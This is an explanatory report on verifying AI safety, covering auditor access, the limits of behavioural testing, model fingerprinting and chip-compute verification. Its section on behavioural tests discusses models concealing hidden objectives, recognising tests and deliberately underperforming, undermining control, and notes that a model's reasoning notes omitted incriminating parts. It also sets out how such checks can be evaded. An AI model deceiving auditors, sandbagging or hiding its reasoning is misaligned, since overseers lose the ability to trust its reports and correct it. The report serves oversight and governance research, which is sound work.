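An auditor's conclusions depend on what it can examine. An auditor with access only to outputs can send requests to the model and read the answers. One with access to documents and staff can study the company's records and question the people who made them. Partial access to the model's internals might include earlier checkpoints, training logs or some of the numbers the model computes while it works. An auditor with the full weights can also alter the model, for example by training away its refusals.

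| Access | A claim the auditor can confirm | A claim the auditor cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model can complete a particular cyberattack | The model has no hidden objective |
| Documents and staff | The company's records show the tests its policy requires | The model did not deliberately underperform on those tests |
| Partial internals | A type of misconduct became more common between two checkpoints | The same misconduct is absent from checkpoints the auditor did not see |
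| Full weights | A specified amount of further training removes the model's refusals | The company monitors its employees' use of the model |

More access to the model does not replace access to the company, because an auditor with the full weights and no documents could not tell whether managers had ignored a warning. But documents can be enough for an important finding. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages it had cut from its February report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR did not need the weights to find the report's argument inadequate.

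The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests of a finished model would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face breach. An annual audit could also miss such a problem unless the auditor examined the training records.

### Can tests of behaviour verify safety?

Some safety claims are about what a model will never do, which is much harder to establish than what it can do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one perfectly during testing gives the same answers as a model without one. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access auditors would need to verify a rule's claims and the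 access they have.

The logic can be written as a formula. If a model passes a test, then

new odds of a hidden objective = old odds × (chance that a model with one passes ÷ chance that a model without one passes)

If both kinds of model always pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many tests the auditor runs. This is a sound objection to treating a clean record as proof.

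If concealment is imperfect, passing a test is still some evidence against a hidden objective. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that Alder-4 has a hidden objective. A model with one would conceal it in 90 per cent of tests, and a model without one would always pass. If the tests are independent, passing twenty of them lowers the suspicion to about 1.3 per cent. But if Alder-4 either recognises all twenty as tests or recognises none, the twenty passes count as only one, and the suspicion falls only to 9.1 per cent.

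An auditor therefore learns more from different kinds of evidence than from repeating similar tests. The auditor could, for example, use a linear probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal computations. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If a probe that caught 95 per cent found nothing in Alder-4, the 9.1 per cent suspicion would fall to 0.5 per cent. If Alder-4's deceptions differed from those the probe was trained on and it caught only half of them, the suspicion would fall to 4.8 per cent.

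Seth and Sankarapu propose combining probes with two other methods. One disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes as expected, and the other compares the model before and after safety training. They acknowledge that these methods could create a new kind of false confidence, since a probe can give repeatable results without detecting what matters. They also think some of this work is impractical for the largest models inside today's secure computing environments.

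Apollo's project at OpenAI combines evidence in a similar way. Apollo examines whether training rewarded models for undermining control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that recognises tests might still leave traces in the training records or in months of ordinary work. The evidence about reasoning may be weak, since GPT-6 Astra's notes often left out incriminating parts, but the other three questions don't depend entirely on it.

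Combined evidence can therefore justify a low estimate of the risk, though not a guarantee. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough to support narrower claims, such as that a capability is present. They would reconsider their position if such tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release. Their survey of 21 laws and policies supports their position less strongly than their logical argument does, because they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

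Illinois avoids most of the problem by having the auditor check compliance, which can largely be established from documents. The public may still read a clean audit as a finding that the model is safe. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, which accounting scholars call the expectation gap.

### Matching the tested model to the one in service

Even a thorough audit reveals little about a product if the company changes the model afterwards. This problem goes back at least to GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage in which ARC Evals, as METR was then called, wrote that reliably judging the launched model's risky capabilities would require experiments on the final version.

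An auditor can identify the version it tested by taking a fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program, called a hash function, calculates from the file of weights. Changing even one weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. If Alder's auditor records the fingerprint in March and calculates it again from the file on Alder's servers in June, a match shows that the file is the same.

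Even if the fingerprints match, the servers may be using a different file to answer customers, and hardware attestation could help detect this. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more dangerous, because developers often round the weights to save memory, which changes the fingerprint but may hardly affect the model's behaviour.

OpenAI points out in a post on third-party evaluations that the same weights can also perform very differently in another scaffold. An auditor should therefore record the scaffold, safety classifiers, standing instructions and tool permissions along with the weights. If Alder gives the same model access to customers' email, the old test results may no longer apply.

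A change log would record each of these changes, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that an old entry no longer matches its fingerprint if someone alters it. Alder could still leave a change out, so the auditor would need to compare the log with other records, such as those of the system that installs new versions. The auditor would also need to keep its own copy of the latest fingerprint.

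The log can then determine what to test again. New training might require the full set of tests, while a new classifier might require only another round of jailbreak attempts. Illinois's law requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, but the developer's framework defines what counts as substantial. If Alder released monthly updates, it would deploy twelve versions between annual audits.

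Auditors can also send secret test requests through ordinary accounts. Suppose the tested version refused 99 per cent of harmful requests and the version in service refuses only 97 per cent. If the auditor sent 20 harmful requests, the weaker version would still have about a 54 per cent chance of refusing them all. With 1,000, the auditor would expect about 30 harmful answers instead of ten, a clear difference. But Alder might ban the accounts long before the auditor had finished, and exempting them from bans would show Alder which accounts to treat carefully.

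### Conflicts of interest and trade secrets

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses its auditor every year. An auditor that writes a damaging report may not be hired again. The state could instead assign auditors and collect their fees from developers, as it will do for the cost of administering the law.

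METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although developers give it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. This creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, but METR could lose that access and the tokens if a developer ended the relationship. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

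Thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI. That work could still make models safer, but it is weaker evidence of independent scrutiny than METR's or Apollo's reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods.

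Developers also have good reasons to limit what evaluators take away, because details of training could help competitors and details of security could help attackers. Evaluators can themselves be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and computers reduces this risk while still letting them see the evidence.

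Redactions are harder to make fair, because readers can't see whether the company has removed a secret or something embarrassing. Anthropic lets METR state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are better than a simple right of approval. Letting a government body with security clearance read the full report would add a further safeguard, but Illinois's law does not guarantee that access.

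### The government's own checker

CAISSI is the obvious federal body for this work, but its annual budget is only $10 million. That would pay for about five laboratory trials like the one in Cambridge, with nothing left for salaries or cyber tests. By comparison, METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

CAISSI has also lost much of its leadership. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre may still do useful work in private, as it did on Fable 5's safeguards, but the public can't judge the quality of unpublished tests.

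Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others hope that closer contact with the president will bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Political interference would be easier to detect if the centre published its methods and results.

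The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the June executive order, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. They rely on the government rather than developers for money, so they could more easily resist pressure from OpenAI or Anthropic than from the White House.

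## Checking chips and computations: proposals to verify limits on AI compute

Outside auditors mostly learn about a company from its records, its staff and its models. Checking compliance with some rules also requires evidence from the hardware. The United States prohibits unlicensed exports of advanced AI chips to China, as a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee explains, so officials need to know where chips end up after a sale. In July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to pace AI development deliberately. Countries could do this by agreeing to cap the size of training runs, but each would want proof that the others were complying.

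Export controls mainly require proof of where a chip is, but a cap on training also requires proof of what the chip computes, which is much harder to get.

### The Chip Security Act

Restricted chips still reach China. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) traced some of them through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports tracking, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. But Nvidia, which designs the chips, calls the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in a low figure, and known cases exclude undetected smuggling.

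The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to make such diversion easier to detect. A House committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could require location signals, but could instead accept periodic audits at the customer's site. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

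The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the Act will probably pass.

### Nvidia's location software

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

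Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool that helps data centres monitor their chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in November 2026 it began to require the tool from companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show US auditors which chips they have and where they are.

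The tool is a program on the customer's servers that sends data about the chips to Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also provides attestation. According to Nvidia, each chip measures its own firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and settings, then signs the result with a key that Nvidia can recognise. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but gives no information about what the customer is computing.

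TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers. But Nvidia has not said exactly which method it will use in audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has checked this number, and that Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement starts or which chips it covers. Nvidia has announced no penalty for refusing. The requirement might not apply to a smuggler who buys through a university, since that buyer isn't a neocloud. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery,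 which could catch some of these cases.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Most proposals for locating smuggled chips measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, instead of relying on GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

The check uses a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The landmark verifies the signature and records the time that has passed. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, then

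greatest possible distance = v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has bought the chip, and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. An answer after 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip isn't in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China. A smuggler could speed up the signal by sending it by radio, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, but to answer in 10 milliseconds the chip would still have to be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore.

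The check is much better at confirming that a chip is in a permitted place than at showing that it isn't. Network congestion, an indirect cable route or the time the chip needs to sign can all delay an answer, and each additional millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. An answer after 25 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hainan or from a chip in Malaysia on a busy network. The landmark can reduce such false alarms by repeating the check and using the fastest answer. Several landmarks in different directions can narrow the area further.

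Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That distance corresponds to an error of only about a third of a millisecond in the round-trip time. The method can therefore show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

These checks are also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Infobae, CSET found in September that location signals were the cheapest of the methods the bill allows. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, which are older than Blackwell.

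### What a location check leaves open

A valid answer proves only that something holding the chip's secret key is near the landmark. If a smuggler extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer for a chip in China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than purpose-built hardware, but argues that a large smuggled data centre would need to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument if each key takes separate work to extract, but a single flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would make deception much easier.

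*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also from IAPS, notes that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage, before the chips are switched on. It suggests using the checks as an initial warning and following up with a video tour or a visit. A visit is more reliable, because the owner could stage the video or generate it with AI.

The most important gap is that location checks don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every location check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this remote access as the easiest option for organizations that can't buy the chips.

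In November 2026, the Commerce Department responded with rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an American supplier who supports the aim but says that customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. The supplier would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped to get approval. A location check can support a licence, but someone still has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

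### What a count of chips reveals

Once officials know how many chips an organization has, they can calculate the largest training run it could do. Alder's 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, passed 10^25 FLOP on the 29th day of training Alder-4. With 100,000 of the same chips, Alder could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. Fleet Intelligence covers about as many chips as this one run would need.

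At that speed, about 7,900 chips would take a full year to reach 10^26 FLOP. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP applied to runs of up to a year, a regulator would not need to examine anyone with fewer chips than that, provided that small owners didn't combine theirs. The threshold would need to fall as chips improved, to about 2,000 if they became four times as fast.

Above that number, a chip count gives only an upper limit. Alder could spend the month using its 100,000 chips to train a model just over the cap or to answer customers' questions, and someone would have to check the computation to know which.

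### Ways to check a computation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of AI chips. It rates them "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari's companion paper on running models, *Beyond Training*, estimates that near-term mechanisms are two to three years away and those that require R&D are five to ten years away.

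These ratings are informed judgements. When a second person rated seven mechanisms from the companion paper, the two raters agreed on five and differed by one level on the other two.

| Method | What the developer claims | What the checker examines | What the checker must trust | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by secure hardware | The chips ran a particular program and stayed within the cap | Signed statements from the chips | The chips' design, keys and protection against tampering | Requires R&D |
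| Training records and partial re-computation | A declared run produced this model | Saved weights and training data | The computers that repeat the work | Requires R&D |
| Monitoring of network traffic and power | No large training run took place | Patterns of activity | The meters, and that nobody disguised the work | Deployable if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| Inspection | The site contains the declared equipment | Chips, cables and logs | That the owner didn't prepare for the visit | Deployable |
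| Interviews | There are no other sites or runs | What employees say | That employees know the facts and can speak freely | Not rated |

### Attestation by secure hardware

Suppose Alder trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to prove it stayed below a cap of 10^26. It could use a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The environment would take a fingerprint of the training program, count the operations and sign both. A regulator would verify the signatures and add up the counts from all the chips, without seeing the weights or the data.

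Existing chips have some of the features needed for verification. Nvidia's H100 can sign statements about its firmware, a process called attestation, and has counters for the operations it performs. But Ansari considers the counters weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because they are meant for debugging and someone who controls the firmware can access them. In April 2026, Ansari reported that the protected mode did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so attestation was then suitable only for much smaller tasks.

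New hardware could be more secure. In one design, called FlexHEG, a separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all its instructions and data transfers. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. No one yet knows how much slower the chip would run if all its data had to pass through the guarantee processor.

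Another design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. This estimate is for a design on paper, and Ansari suspects the blocks would need to be larger once engineers added protection against known attacks. An assessment that Ansari cites found no working prototype of such on-chip controls, so no one has measured their error rates.

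### Training records and re-computation

A developer could also prove what it did by keeping records that someone else can test. During training, Alder would save the weights at regular intervals and immediately send the regulator a fingerprint of each saved file and of the data used since the previous save. Alder would keep the files, but if it later altered them or the data, they would no longer match the fingerprints the regulator already had.

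After training, the regulator would pick some intervals at random. For each one, a computer would start from the weights saved at the beginning of the interval, repeat the training with the recorded data and compare the result with the weights saved at the end. Small differences are normal, since chips may round numbers differently, so the regulator would need to decide in advance how large a difference to accept. Accepting larger differences would make cheating harder to detect.

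Repeating the whole run would double the computation, but repeating a sample can be enough. Suppose Alder's records cover 10,000 intervals and the regulator repeats 300 of them, which takes 3 per cent of the original computation. If Alder had falsified 1 per cent of the intervals, the regulator would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, but only a 3 per cent chance if Alder had falsified a single interval. The method is therefore good at catching a largely invented history but would probably miss one small, important change, such as a brief round of training on forbidden data.

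Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which the chips' firmware saves the records and inspectors collect them from a sample of chips. The two sides would repeat the computation on a neutral cluster that both trust, so that neither has to hand its weights to the other. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace the neutral cluster, but Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for training runs of this size. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet developed a provably secure and efficient version of his scheme.

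Even perfect records of one run don't rule out another. If Alder had its 100,000 chips for 60 days and the records cover only 29, the remaining 31 days are enough for a second run of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would need an explanation for all the time the chips were available, including time used to serve customers. This is why re-computation depends on a reliable count of chips.

### Network traffic and power

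Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, so they send each other more data than chips that answer separate requests. A monitor can measure this traffic without reading its content. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used signs such as network traffic, power consumption and how heavily the chips were used.

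As with Fable 5's safety classifiers, most alarms could still be false if large training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier correctly labelled 95 per cent of training runs and 95 per cent of other jobs, only 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Inspectors could use the classifier to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone. The 95 per cent figure also comes from tests in which nobody tried to fool the classifier, and no one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

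A stricter version would limit the traffic instead of observing it. One proposal would let chips communicate quickly within an approved group but at less than one gigabyte a second with chips outside it. A full set of updates for Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending it over a single link at one gigabyte a second would take 13.5 minutes. Ordinary training would become much slower if it had to wait that long after every step.

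But developers are learning to train with much less communication. The INTELLECT-1 training run, which Ansari cites, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Groups could also send parts of an update over many links at once. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. If this works at the frontier, which is unclear, traffic limits and traffic monitoring will become less useful. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative and notes that nobody has calculated a limit that would stop frontier training without obstructing other scientific computing.

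### Inspections and interviews

Inspections need the least new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register, follow the cables and copy the logs. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 of Alder's 100,000 declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include a missing one about 95 per cent of the time. If only 100 were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

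Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors come at random or at very short notice for this reason. The bill leaves the details to the Commerce Department, which could still require unannounced visits.

The nuclear comparison also shows that inspectors need more than site visits. According to Ansari, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines visits with records of all declared nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. For AI, a register of chips could serve the same purpose as the material records. But the most demanding kind of AI inspection, with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, isn't yet practical.

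Interviews can reveal things that no sample of declared chips would. An engineer may know about a second data centre, or remember an order to switch off logging for a weekend. Inspectors could interview several employees separately and compare their accounts with the records. But a company or government can restrict what employees know and punish those who talk, so interviews that reveal no violations are weak evidence of compliance unless employees have real protection. Even one detailed disclosure, however, can help inspectors identify where to look.

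### Objections to checking chips

Developers worry about their secrets because training records contain the data, methods and weights that a competitor or a foreign government would want. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* presents a trade association's objection to a version of the bill that mentioned "workload verification methods". The association fears that customers abroad will avoid American chips if they think the US government can learn what they compute.

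Location checks largely avoid this objection, because a signed random number contains no information about a model. Fleet Intelligence collects more data, including how busy the chips are, but Nvidia publishes the program's source code so that customers can see what it sends. Verifying a workload is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Fingerprints and neutral clusters reduce what a developer must reveal, but someone has to guard the cluster. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict.

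Secure hardware also has flaws. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, and an attacker who holds a chip can learn about its secrets by measuring its power use. Ansari argues that the protection needed depends on the opponent. To deter a company that wants to avoid licensing costs, it only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory can probably open any chip, but opening thousands one by one would be impractical.

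Ansari therefore proposes hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals and inspections do, instead of hardware that nobody can break. This seems more realistic, but it works only if inspectors can later examine the chips. It also doesn't help if a state inserts a weakness at the factory, where one change affects every chip.

Remote control is the most politically sensitive issue. If officials can see that a chip is in the wrong country, they may want to switch it off remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's objection that kill switches would give hackers a way in. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having built. A government with a kill switch could also cut off foreign hospitals and banks as suddenly as the June order cut off Fable 5 users.

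The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip or change how it works. Knowing a chip's location may be enough to enforce export controls, since the government can prosecute the seller and Nvidia can refuse further orders.

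That limit may not last, because Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before going online. Anyone who could withhold the licence could then disable the chip. Some designs would require several governments to consent before a chip stopped working, which would make abuse harder, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

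Anyone enforcing a cap on training has to account for undeclared chips. If a country with a million chips hid 5 per cent of them, those 50,000 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. They would be hard to hide completely, because at about one kilowatt each they would use 50 megawatts, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. But heat and power use don't show whether the computers are training a model or simulating the climate.

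Registering chips when they leave the factory would be easier. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips as of 2023. A register started now would still miss chips already sold, and it would need China's cooperation to cover those made in Chinese factories.

The last difficulty is how long on-chip controls would take to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough data centres had them. Counting from April 2026, that means between late 2031 and 2034. By then, advanced chip production may have spread to more countries, and it would be much harder to make every manufacturer include the controls.

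This is a strong reason to start the research early, but not to wait until it is finished. Nvidia used software to add location checks to existing chips, and inspections need no new chips. Governments could start with these methods for modest agreements, then tighten the limits as better hardware becomes available.

### Verification between the United States and China

A cap on AI training would achieve little without both the United States and China. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue talks about advanced AI, Axios reported. Neither step limits computing, so inspectors do not yet have anything to verify.

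An agreement on limits would need stronger evidence than export controls do, because a smuggler has to deceive Nvidia and the US government, whereas a state that broke a treaty could order its own data centres, engineers and chip factories to help with the deception. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use rely on technology that companies already run commercially, but that none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself. For training, the hardware paper similarly finds that the tools a treaty would need most, including operation counters and provable training records, are the furthest from being ready.

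Each side would also have to trust the equipment. China is unlikely to accept attestation that depends on keys held by an American company, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components for the guarantee processor, so that anyone can examine how it works. Both governments would still need to confirm that the manufactured chips match the published design, for example by taking apart a random sample.

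Two countries could more easily agree to count chips and visit data centres, because neither would have to install hardware that the other controls. These checks could help verify a limit on how many chips a site contains, even if they couldn't yet prove what those chips had computed.
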